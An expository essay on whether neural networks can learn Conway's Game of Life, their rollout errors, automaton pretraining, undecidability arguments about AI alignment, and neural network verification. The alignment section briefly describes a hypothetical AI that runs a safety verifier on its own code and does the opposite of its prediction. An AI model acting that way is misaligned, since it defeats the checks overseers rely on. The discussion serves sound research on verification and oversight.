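Neural networks can learn Life's rule perfectly, but training often fails to find it, even when the network is large enough to represent it. Some networks predict one step almost perfectly but go wrong over longer runs. In several experiments, matching the network's design to the rule helped more than making the network larger.

Life is a useful test because we know the true rule, whereas nobody has an exact rule for how a language model should continue a story. A cell's next state depends on only nine cells, including itself, and these have 2⁹, or 512, possible arrangements. If a network's prediction for a cell depends only on those nine cells, researchers can test all 512 and find out for certain whether it has learned the rule. A network that takes in the whole grid is harder to check, because even an 8-by-8 grid has 2⁶⁴ possible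 states, or about 18 billion billion. Researchers have to rely on tests on new boards and over long runs, and on evidence from inside the network.

### Twenty-five weights are enough

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, worked out by hand a small network that applies Conway's rule. It is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same weights to every small patch of the grid, much as Life applies the same rule to every cell. It has 25 weights, counting the extra adjustable number in each unit. Suppose a cell has *n* live neighbours, and let *c* be 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. Two units take in the 3-by-3 patch around the cell and calculate

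*A* = max(0, *n* + 0.1*c* − 3)

*B* = max(0, *n* + *c* − 2)

A third unit calculates max(0, *B* − 10*A*), which is 1 if the cell will be alive and 0 if it will be dead:

| Cell now | Live neighbours | *A* | *B* | Third unit | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| Dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
| Dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Dead |
| Alive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| Alive | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
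| Alive | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Alive |
| Alive | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 | Dead |

*B* is positive when there are enough live cells, and *A* cancels it when there are too many. A final unit turns the result into a probability close to 0 or 1.

Springer and Kenyon then gave 64 networks of this design random starting weights and trained each one on a million random boards. Only three of them (4.7 per cent) learned the rule. Wider networks did better, and more than half succeeded once each layer had three times the minimum number of units. Predicting two steps ahead took four times the minimum width. For three or more steps, fewer than half of the networks succeeded at any width the researchers tried, up to 24 times the minimum.

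Their explanation draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. On this view, a large network learns well because it contains many smaller networks, a few of which happen to start with suitable weights. A wider network contains more of these smaller networks, so it is more likely to include a suitable one. The smallest networks were very sensitive to their starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of a successful network and reversed the sign of one at random, training failed about 20 per cent of the time. With four to six reversals, it failed more than half the time. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't directly prove it, because they didn't isolate the smaller networks responsible for the larger networks' success.

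When the sign of one parameter was reversed in a network that had already learned the rule, retraining failed to recover it in about 90 per cent of cases.

The choice of training boards also mattered. When trained on boards that started with 35 per cent of their cells alive, the smallest networks succeeded 14 per cent of the time, about three times as often as when trained on boards of every density. Springer and Kenyon suggest that boards near 35 per cent density contain the most births and survivals, the cases a network most needs in its training data.

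### A better curve

The units in those networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the smallest design and tried ten different functions:

| Function | Runs that learned Life |
|---|---|
| ReLU: negative totals become zero | 0 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU: negative totals shrink | 4 of 16 |
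| Absolute value | 8 of 16 |
| Square | 15 of 16 |
| Quadratic curve with trainable coefficients | 128 of 128 |

The quadratic version had 34 trainable numbers. It also succeeded in all 128 runs when the researchers froze the weights of the later layers, leaving 29 to train.

A quadratic curve suits Life because a cell lives only if it has neither too few nor too many live neighbours. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so the hand-built network needs two ReLU units to make a curve that rises and then falls, whereas one quadratic unit is enough. Let *s* = *n* + *c*/2, where *n* is the number of live neighbours and *c* is 1 if the cell is alive now and 0 if it is dead. The cell will be alive at the next step exactly when *s* is between 2.5 and 3.5. The curve 1 − (*s* − 3)² is at least 0.75 in that range and at most 0 for every other possible value of *s*.

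The shape isn't the whole explanation, though, because a version of ReLU with a trainable slope for negative totals succeeded in 124 of 128 runs but only occasionally took on a shape that both falls and rises. Ahmed and Davis suspect that smoothness also helps, but that doesn't explain this function's success, since it has a sharp corner.

Their results show that the earlier failures came from a poor match between the function and the rule, and that extra width was only one way to overcome it. A convolutional network of this kind starts with two of the most important facts about Life built in: only the nearest cells matter, and the same rule applies everywhere. The results therefore don't show that a tiny network can discover Life without prior knowledge.

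### One step ahead, and many

In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and uses attention to draw information from earlier ones. LifeGPT started with much less information about the grid. It received each 32-by-32 board as a string of 1,024 digits and was not given the grid's width or the fact that opposite edges were joined.

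After training on 10,000 pairs of boards, the network predicted the next step perfectly for 109 of 110 new boards. Accuracy again depended on the mix of training boards. A version trained only on boards with about half the cells alive sometimes got fewer than 80 per cent of cells right on boards with 10 to 30 per cent alive.

A later model, AutomataGPT, handles many different rules. *The Geometry of Logic* (Lopes, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its one-step accuracy was 98.5 per cent on rules absent from its training data. But *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the prompt included the rule. The result therefore shows that a transformer can apply an unfamiliar rule, which is easier than inferring one.

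To predict further ahead, researchers feed each predicted board back in as the next input, a procedure called a rollout. Berkovich and Buehler ran 249-step rollouts of LifeGPT from ten starting patterns. Seven were perfect. The other three, which started from a glider, an R-pentomino and a random board, each went wrong after a step with one or two incorrect cells. The R-pentomino's first error came at the fifth board. Berkovich and Buehler conclude that LifeGPT had learned a very good approximation of Life rather than the exact rule.

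A small error rate matters much more in a rollout because, as on a test that accepts only perfect answers, every part has to be right. Eight steps on an 8-by-8 grid make 512 predictions. If errors were independent, perfect rollouts would be this common:

| Cells right | Perfect rollouts |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.6% |
| 99.8% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 60% |
| 99.99% | 95% |

A version of LifeGPT tested on unfamiliar rules got 99.8 per cent of cells right and completed 64 per cent of its rollouts, presumably because its errors clustered in the other rollouts.

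Predicting a distant state in one go doesn't avoid the problem. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) found that models could skip one step of a one-dimensional automaton but struggled to skip two or three, even when they were given the rule. Working step by step gave better results at every distance tested.

### Having the information and using it

The LifeGPT rollout figure comes from a study of world models, networks that learn how a world changes by observing it. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) showed each network eight steps of an automaton on an 8-by-8 grid with joined edges and asked it to predict the next eight. A rollout counted as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right.

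In the simplest version, the rule was always Life. One transformer read the grid row by row as a single line, with position encoded only as distances along that line, and completed 39.1 per cent of the rollouts. The neighbour on the right is one place further along the line for most cells, but seven places back for the last cell in a row, because the grid's edges are joined. The 28 border cells accounted for 95 per cent of the errors. When Guo and Liu encoded the row and column separately, the same transformer completed every rollout, with no extra weights. A transformer that learned its own code for each position also completed every rollout, so reading the grid as a line makes Life harder to learn but not impossible.

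They also tested a denoiser, a network that starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a prediction. When it worked on all eight future boards at once, it completed 42.2 per cent of Life rollouts. When it finished each board before starting the next, it completed 99.9 per cent, with the same weights and the same number of passes through the network. The order hardly mattered for a simulation of billiard balls, where the scores were 99.2 and 100 per cent. A free ball's later position can be calculated directly from its present position and speed, whereas a later Life board has to be worked out through every step in between. A later board also can't confirm a guess about an earlier one, because several boards can lead to the same next board.

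A poor score doesn't always mean a network has failed to learn the rule. The denoiser's weights were good enough for nearly perfect rollouts, but one way of running it didn't make full use of them.

A harder version of the test used all 262,144 Life-like rules, half for training and half for testing. The network had to work out an unfamiliar rule from eight boards it had seen. An ordinary convolutional network that was perfect on Life got 96.3 per cent of cells right but completed only 18.9 per cent of rollouts. It had access to all the information it needed, and five times as much training didn't help.

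Size was not a reliable solution either. Four ordinary transformers, from the smallest to the largest, gave these results on unfamiliar rules:

| Weights | Perfect rollouts |
|---|---|
| 166,000 | 25.8% |
| 925,000 | 85.6% |
| 2.87 million | 37.3% |
| 6.58 million | 52.7% |

To infer a rule, a network has to connect each arrangement of cells with the state that followed it, which appears one board later in the input. Guo and Liu put the two together by adding the 3-by-3 patch around each cell on the previous board to that cell's token. The smallest transformer's score then rose from 25.8 to 99.9 per cent. Another model, which they designed around such pairs, completed every rollout with only 2,600 weights.

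These experiments used small grids and limited training, so the ordinary designs might have succeeded with much more training. But like the results for the 25-weight network, they show that training may not find a solution even when some set of weights would work or the network has access to the necessary information.

Building structure into a network can also reduce the number of examples it needs. Lopes and colleagues designed a transformer that keeps the values in a problem separate from the signals that control what happens to them. After training on ten Life examples and altered copies of them, it predicted 89 per cent of new boards perfectly, compared with 81 per cent for an ordinary transformer. On boards unlike those in training, it scored 79 per cent and the ordinary transformer 69 per cent, but those scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

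### Looking for the rule inside

High accuracy doesn't show how a network makes its predictions. Kazemian and colleagues studied how two-layer transformers make theirs when they have to infer new rules from examples. The automata were either one-dimensional or two-dimensional with only the four adjacent cells as neighbours, so they did not include Life. In rollouts under fixed rules, the networks predicted at least 99.99 per cent of cells correctly.

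The researchers had worked out how two layers could do this. The first layer gathers the states of the cells that determine a cell's next state. The second finds earlier places with the same arrangement and copies the state that followed. This adapts a language model's induction heads to a grid. For example, if the cells 110 led to a live cell earlier, the network predicts a live cell when 110 comes up again.

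Some of the rules involved chance, so the network should base its predictions on how often each result occurred. Suppose an arrangement has appeared eight times and led to a live cell six times. If every probability of a live cell was equally likely at the outset, the best estimate is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70 per cent. The trained networks' predictions were very close to estimates calculated this way.

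To test their account, Kazemian and colleagues blocked attention to the cells it identified as important. Accuracy fell, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen cells had little effect. This is strong evidence for their account. The networks' weights held a method for finding a rule from examples, rather than any particular rule. Every test included at least one earlier example of each arrangement, so the networks always had an example to copy.

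*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes training a model with the results of certain arrangements hidden every time they occurred. The model could learn these results only indirectly, from the errors that a wrong prediction caused in visible cells at later steps. One of the rules was Rule 150, in which a cell is on if an odd number of the three cells above it were on. Changing any one of the three reverses the result, so a network that predicted from the most similar arrangements would get the hidden one wrong. A network that gets it right must be doing more than blending the cases it has seen.

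### Training on automata to learn other things

Researchers have also asked whether predicting automata makes a network better at other tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2, each on a single elementary automaton. They then froze each network, added new input and output layers, and trained only those layers on two puzzles about changing shapes and on predicting chess moves. For comparison, they did the same with a network with random weights.

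Networks that had trained on more complex automata generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better. Networks trained on rules from Wolfram's classes 3 and 4 did better than those trained on classes 1 and 2, and those trained on class 4 did best at chess. Networks trained on some class 3 rules, including Rules 105, 146 and 150, did badly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between order and randomness. This is a version of the edge of chaos, an idea the computer scientist Christopher Langton introduced in 1990. He argued that automata between order and disorder are best suited to complex computation.

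The correlation with complexity is real, but the evidence for a sweet spot is weaker. Something about the unsuccessful rules made them poor training material. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they were too random to learn from, but they aren't noise. Each rule has a table of only eight entries, which determines the next row exactly. Rule 150 can even be predicted far ahead by a shortcut like the one for Rule 90, and Rule 105 gives the opposite output to Rule 150.

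Almost all the networks eventually solved the puzzles, so the results for those tasks show differences in how quickly the networks learned rather than in their final ability. The study also included no network trained on text, so it can't show how training on automata compares with training on ordinary data. Its suggestion that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity goes far beyond these results.

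### Automata before text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) made a more direct test in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, using language models with 400 million to 3 billion weights. A neural cellular automaton uses a small neural network as its rule. Other researchers had trained these small networks to grow a single cell into a chosen picture. Lee and colleagues instead gave them random weights to get a huge variety of rules.

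The procedure had four steps:

1. Choose random weights for the small network, fill a 12-by-12 grid at random with cells in ten possible states, and run the automaton.
2. Compress the resulting history with gzip, a common file-compression program. Keep it only if the compressed file is more than half the original size, which excludes very repetitive histories.
3. Turn each 2-by-2 block of cells into a token, and train a language model to predict the next token. Each history has its own rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the earlier boards.
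4. Replace the model's input and output layers, then train it on ordinary text in the usual way.

The first stage used 164 million automaton tokens. For comparison, other models spent that stage on web text or on strings of nested brackets, or skipped it. The table gives results for models with 1.6 billion weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better, while higher is better on the other tests:

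| Test | No first stage | Web text | Brackets | Automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 14.66 | 14.69 | 14.36 | 13.82 |
| Perplexity on mathematical text | 8.11 | 8.14 | 7.91 | 7.70 |
| Perplexity on code | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| School maths, solved within 32 tries | 36.6% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| Programming, solved within 32 tries | 13.9% | 12.6% | 14.3% | 13.8% |
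| Mixed reasoning, one try | 15.4% | 15.9% | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Mixed reasoning, within four tries | 25.9% | 29.7% | 22.7% | 36.5% |

Training on automata first reduced perplexity by about 4 to 6 per cent. During later training, these models also reached the final perplexity of a model without that first stage 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The gains in reasoning were smaller and less consistent. The large improvement on the mixed test appeared only when the model had several tries, and programming did not improve within 32 tries.

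The advantage of automata over text in the first stage of training is less surprising than it sounds. These models went on to train on 9 billion tokens of web text, so another 164 million added less than 2 per cent and could hardly be expected to help. A comparison with ten times as much text in the first stage is more impressive, because the automaton-trained model still had about 5 per cent lower perplexity.

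The best level of complexity depended on what the model would learn next. Histories that gzip compressed to more than half their size worked best for web text, while those that compressed to 30 to 40 per cent worked best for code. Code itself also compressed further than web text, to about 32 per cent of its size compared with 60 to 70 per cent. This suggests matching the automata's complexity to the task rather than looking for a single best level for intelligence.

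Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, since resetting their weights after the first stage hurt performance the most. The automaton-trained models also had 22 times as many heads that behaved like induction heads as untrained models, which supports the idea that they had learned a general way to use earlier examples. But training on text also produces induction heads, so this comparison doesn't show that training on automata is better at producing them.

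The largest model in the study trained on 98 billion tokens of text, while leading language models train on trillions. Its advantage in speed was still growing at the end of training, but nobody knows whether that would continue. As the amount of automaton data increased, the benefit levelled off for automata with ten or fifteen states per cell but kept growing for those with two, as in Life. Every model in the study learned language from text, so the results support automata as a first stage of training but not as a replacement for text.

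## Do Life's limits on prediction apply to neural networks?

Life's undecidability applies to a language model only if the model can run forever with unlimited memory. The limits for real networks are more practical, because there are too many possible inputs to test and proving something about all of them at once usually takes too much computation. Neither limit explains why it is so hard to predict, before training, what a network will be able to do.

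The argument from Life to networks has three steps:

1. Life is universal, so no algorithm can determine the fate of every pattern.
2. Neural networks are universal too, so no algorithm can determine what every network will do.
3. Nobody can therefore foresee how neural networks will behave.

The first step is a theorem. The second is true of only some systems that contain networks. The third doesn't follow even where the second is true, because a question can be undecidable for a whole class of systems and still be easy to answer for many of them, as it is for a blinker in Life.

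### One pass through a network

A trained network has fixed weights, and a single pass through its layers takes a fixed number of simple operations, so it always finishes. A language model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. A program could therefore answer any yes-or-no question about the model's next token by trying them all. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about any network with an input of *L* bits, which has 2 to the power of *L* cases to check.

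Letting the model read its own output doesn't change this if the window stays the same size. Suppose the model always picks the most probable token, and the oldest token drops out of the window whenever a new one comes in. The contents of the window then determine all later text. With 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contents, so the text must eventually repeat, just as Life must on a finite grid. Whether the model will ever produce a certain word is therefore decidable.

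Undecidability can return if the input can be any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange's *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines whether a given transformer has any input that produces a particular kind of output. No algorithm can answer this in every case for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. The question becomes decidable if the transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do.

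### A language model with unlimited memory

A language model can be universal if it has somewhere to keep an unlimited amount of text. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved this for a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that Hao Wang described in 1963 and that resembles the cyclic tag systems in Cook's proof about Rule 110. A Lag system looks at the first few symbols of a string, adds one or more symbols to the end according to a fixed list of rules, and deletes the first symbol. Here is a small example with the rules aa → b, ab → a, bb → a and ba → ab:

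| Current string | First two symbols | Added to the end | Next string |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab | aa | b | abb |
| abb | ab | a | bba |
| bba | bb | a | baa |
| baa | ba | ab | aaab |

The string serves as the memory. The system can reach any part of it by moving symbols from the front to the back. A rule that adds one symbol leaves the length unchanged, because the system also deletes one. The memory can grow only through rules that add two.

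The proof has four steps:

1. Start with a universal Turing machine that has only 15 states and two symbols.
2. Translate it into a Lag system, which needs 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Each rule reads two symbols.
3. Find a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every input, that makes Gemini apply every one of the rules correctly.
4. Give Gemini the first two symbols of the string, add its answer to the end, move along by one symbol and repeat.

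Checking 2,027 cases proves that the computation will be correct however long it runs, because every step falls under one of them. Similarly, checking 512 cases is enough to show that a network has learned Life's rule.

The proof makes some assumptions that don't hold when people use a chatbot. The model must always give the same answer to the same input, so Schuurmans and colleagues removed the usual randomness from its choice of tokens. The string outside the context window must be able to grow without limit. The model must also read from the front of the string while its output is added to the far end, although it was trained to predict the token directly after the text it has read. The universal computer is the model together with this procedure and an unlimited string, although Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided".

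With these assumptions, no algorithm can determine, for every starting string, whether the system will ever stop. The result has little bearing on ordinary conversations, because the proof needs a carefully designed prompt and starting string, much as a computer in Life needs a carefully designed pattern. An AI agent that saves notes to files comes closer to the proof's conditions, but its disk is finite too.

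### Rice's theorem and alignment

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to nearly everything else that programs do. If a yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is.

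*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which turns the halting problem into a question of this kind. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever delete a user's files. For any program X, we could write a new program that simulates X without letting it touch the files, then deletes them if X stops. The new program deletes the files exactly when X stops, so the checker's answer would also tell us whether X stops, which would solve the halting problem.

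According to Melo and colleagues, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) used such results to argue that no algorithm can determine for every AI system whether it would harm people. Melo and colleagues extend the argument to alignment, meaning whether a system does what its designers intend. They assume we already have a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable. Even then, no verifier can determine, for every possible AI program, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. They illustrate this with an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

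Rice's theorem applies to a verifier that must handle every possible program and always reach an answer. A developer needs to check only one system, or a few, and a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" can still be useful if its other answers are right. The theorem does not rule out a verifier with either of these limits.

Real computers also have finite memories, so questions about them are decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer would take a much larger one, and checking that would take a larger one still. This is a good argument about the computing resources needed, but it no longer depends on undecidability. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* also invokes Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement is true in every finite structure. The theorem concerns finite structures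 of every size, so questions about a single machine of known size remain decidable.

### Designing systems that can be checked

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts already proved to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it, rather than concluding that aligned AI is impossible. Their clearest example is stopping. One layer of a network always finishes, so any finite stack of layers does too. They leave alignment in language models to later work. It will be harder because two harmless parts can do harm together, as when one program finds private addresses and another posts whatever it receives.

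Their second proposal is to require every system to stop. If a model always finishes, the judge can examine each output before anyone sees it and replace any unacceptable output with a stock reply. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input. But the judge may still let harmful answers through, because nobody knows how to write a program that recognises all of them.

Loops weaken the guarantee. Developers make a language model stop by limiting the number of tokens it can produce, but an agent calls the model again and again, and may never finish. A series of outputs that the judge accepts one at a time could also be harmful as a whole. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the total number of steps, which would work. They also suggest giving the system a goal whose value falls as time passes, for example

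value = reward − *α* exp(*βt*)

where *t* is the running time and *α* and *β* are positive constants. The cost eventually exceeds any possible reward, so a system that pursued this goal would want to stop. But this assumes that the system really does pursue the goal its designers gave it, which is what the verifier was supposed to establish.

### Decidable but too slow

Trying every input is infeasible even for short texts. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and testing a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can run the model but not look inside it can do no better than trying every input in the worst case. Any one of the inputs could be the only one that produces a forbidden answer.

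A verifier that uses the weights can do much better, because it can check many inputs at once. Suppose a network's units use ReLU, so each either passes on its total or outputs zero. Once we fix which units pass on their totals and which output zero, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard methods can quickly check whether any allowed input gives a forbidden output. The difficulty is that a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, of these combinations.

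*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this difficulty is probably unavoidable. The reachability problem is to decide whether some allowed input produces an output of a given kind. It is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a short proof of a correct "yes", but a fast method for solving every case would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as those problems, even for networks with a single layer.

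We can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one condition of the puzzle is "*x* or *y* or not *z*". The ReLU unit max(0, *z* − *x* − *y*) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one unit for each condition, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all the units output 0. A fast verifier could therefore solve any puzzle of this kind, including very large ones that no known method can solve.

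The theoretical limits can be worse for transformers. Sälzer and colleagues found that the question they studied is NEXPTIME-hard in some settings, even with fixed-size numbers. Mathematicians have proved that problems this hard have no fast general solution, but they only suspect this of NP-complete problems.

### What verifiers can check

These results are about the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Most of the best verifiers start by working out the range of values that each unit can take. For example, if a unit has weights 3 and −4, and its inputs are within 0.1 of 2 and 1, its total must be between 1.3 and 2.7. The verifier works out these ranges layer by layer. If the final range contains no forbidden output, the verifier has proved the property for every input in the original range.

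The ranges tend to become too wide. If two units always have the same activation, somewhere between 1.9 and 2.1, the difference between them is always 0, but their ranges alone would allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Verifiers keep track of such relationships between units by using more precise shapes than ranges. When that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases, for instance by whether a unit is on or off, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

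An annual competition shows what these methods can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, answered 3,108.

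The networks were small by the standards of modern AI, or the questions about them were narrow:

| Network | Weights | Example of what the programs had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone is stable over a range of states |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its category |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right over ranges of five measurements |
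| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changing certain pixels slightly doesn't change the label |

Nearly a third of the questions were about the sentence classifiers. Each classifier receives 30 numbers that a language model has produced from a sentence, and the proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model. The vision test uses shallow, narrow transformers because larger ones are hard to verify. A success rate of 94 per cent on these questions therefore doesn't mean that verification is nearly solved.

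Some fairly small networks are still difficult. One set of questions was about image classifiers trained to resist small changes to the picture. Before the competition, the organisers of that test ran the winning program on 60,000 questions about these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The program ran out of time on 5 per cent of them overall, and on 14 per cent for the worst network. Memory is another limit. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), standard programs have to fit all of a network's weights, and the extra numbers they need for the proof, on a single processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted methods from the training of large models to spread the work over several processors.

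Verifiers can also be wrong. The program that came fourth in the competition gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner gave only one. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software.

### Guarantees for language models

Researchers have only begun to verify language models, and mostly old ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text could change the next token that GPT-2 small predicts. This model has 124 million weights, and the researchers know of no earlier check of a whole language model that size. The changes they consider typically reach only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the guarantee doesn't cover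 replacing even one word. For calculations across several layers, they estimated part of the error by sampling and added a safety margin, so those results are not strict proofs.

The method gets much weaker as models grow. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, it could guarantee only 41 per cent of cases, although a search found no counterexamples in 91 per cent. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

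Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, covered larger changes, including replacing words with synonyms, but had to check GPT-2 one layer at a time. They hope to combine these checks into a proof about the whole model, which would require every possible output of one layer to lie within the region verified for the next. The verified regions are still too small, by a factor of about five in one of the layers they examined.

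They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21 per cent of the time. No verifier can prove that synonyms don't matter to a model if they do. Developers may have to train models to be more consistent before verifiers can prove much about them. They will also need to state precisely what to prove, which is much easier for a picture's label than for a helpful answer.

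### Before and after training

The discussion so far has been about predicting what a trained network will do. Most of the surprise about emergent capabilities comes from a separate problem, predicting a network's capabilities before training it.

Three-digit addition shows the difference. There are 810,000 such sums, so once a model exists, anyone with access to it can test it on all of them in a fixed wording and count the correct answers. Undecidability is not an obstacle here. Yet nobody could have been confident from the smaller GPT-3 models' low scores alone that the largest model would get most of the sums right.

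Undecidability also isn't what makes it hard to predict, before training, what a network will learn. Training takes a finite number of steps, so in principle we can find out by running the whole process with the same data and random seed and testing the result. But this isn't a forecast, because it requires training the network first. This resembles computational irreducibility in Life, except that nobody has shown that training has no shortcut.

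Forecasters also lack information that a person watching a Life grid would have. They may not know exactly what text the developers will use, and this can matter a great deal, as it did for the model that learned Basque much better when its training text included some English. They can't know how the random seed will turn out, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment the seed often determined whether a small network learned to add long numbers. Developers may also choose later stages of training only after seeing the results of the first.

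Even if we knew all the training data and the random seed, we would have no theory for working out a model's abilities from them. In Life, we can calculate each step from the rule and the starting pattern, and we can recognise a glider when one appears. The training rule is just as explicit, but it produces billions of weights, and researchers usually have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

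We can't predict which abilities training will give a network just from knowing that it is universal. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that even language models with random weights can be universal. They kept the models' random weights fixed and trained only a code that translated the symbols of a Lag system into inputs for the model and its outputs back into symbols. Once a model was above a certain size, they could find a code that made it apply all 1,857 rules of a universal system correctly. A network that produces gibberish and one that writes working software can therefore both be universal.

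No known theorem rules out a better theory of training. Scaling laws and forecasts of induction heads already predict parts of the outcome of training. How much such methods can predict is an open scientific question, and the undecidability of Life has no bearing on it.

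## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Whether the comparison holds depends on which part of a neural network we compare to Life's rule. If we compare the rule to the weights, the two systems have little in common. If we compare it to the arithmetic a network performs, they are very alike, and the common objection that Life is transparent while networks aren't is mostly wrong. If we compare it to the training algorithm, both show how structures can form without a designer, but Life has no equivalent of the objective and data that shape a network.

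### Life's rule as the weights

The most obvious candidate for a network's rule is its weights, because they determine what the network does, just as the rule B3/S23 determines what happens on a Life grid. But a Life-like rule consists of only 18 yes-or-no settings, or 18 bits, while the largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, or 2.8 trillion bits if each weight is stored in 16 bits. Every cell of a Life grid also uses the same 18 settings, whereas training adjusts each weight separately.

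Life is surprising because a very short rule produces complex behaviour. A neural network whose rule takes trillions of bits to write down is not evidence that simple rules can do the same. It is also much harder to learn anything from reading such a rule. Eppstein could tell that patterns grow for ever from one setting in a Life-like rule, that a dead cell with a single live neighbour comes alive, but nobody can identify an ability of a language model from one of its weights.

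The comparison holds for one special kind of network. Cohen and Gilmore (2026) point out in *ConwayNet* that a convolutional network that applies the same weights at every step can reproduce an automaton's rule exactly. Springer and Kenyon's 25 weights express Conway's rule in this way. In most networks, however, each layer has its own learned weights.

### Life's rule as the arithmetic

A network's arithmetic is as easy to look up as Conway's rule, and it is the same for every network of the same design, whatever the network has learned. On this view, the weights correspond to Life's starting pattern, which also varies while the rule stays the same.

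Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, draws a similar comparison with ordinary computers. He likens the weights to a compiled program, the string of 0s and 1s that a processor runs, and the network's design to the processor. A computer built in Life fits alongside:

| Computer built in Life | Neural network | Ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
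| Conway's rule | The arithmetic and the plan of the layers | The processor |
| The lasting parts of the pattern | The weights | The compiled program |
| The gliders passing between them | The activations | The contents of memory |
| A glider stream that stands for a number | A neuron or feature | A variable |

The objection about transparency is that nobody can see how a neural network works in the way that anyone can see how Life works. Cohen and Gilmore make this objection, writing that people can read both the software and the hardware of a Life computer off the grid, and that "neural networks offer nothing comparable".

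Anyone who has a model's file can read the exact value of every weight. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the same input gives the same output, apart from randomness that developers add and tiny rounding differences between computers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes researchers at Anthropic who say they "understand exactly the mathematics of the trained network". Many companies keep their weights secret, but publishing them doesn't make them easier to understand.

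We can't tell what a network's weights mean just by looking at them. Olah compares this to reading the line of code `y = x + 5` without knowing what *x* and *y* are. Suppose that a weight of 0.7 connects two units, so that when the first unit's activation rises by 1, the second unit's total rises by 0.7. This weight makes sense only if we know what the units do, for example that the first detects mentions of Texas and the second makes the word "Austin" more likely. The activations are no easier to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the raw numbers as "opaque to a human reader".

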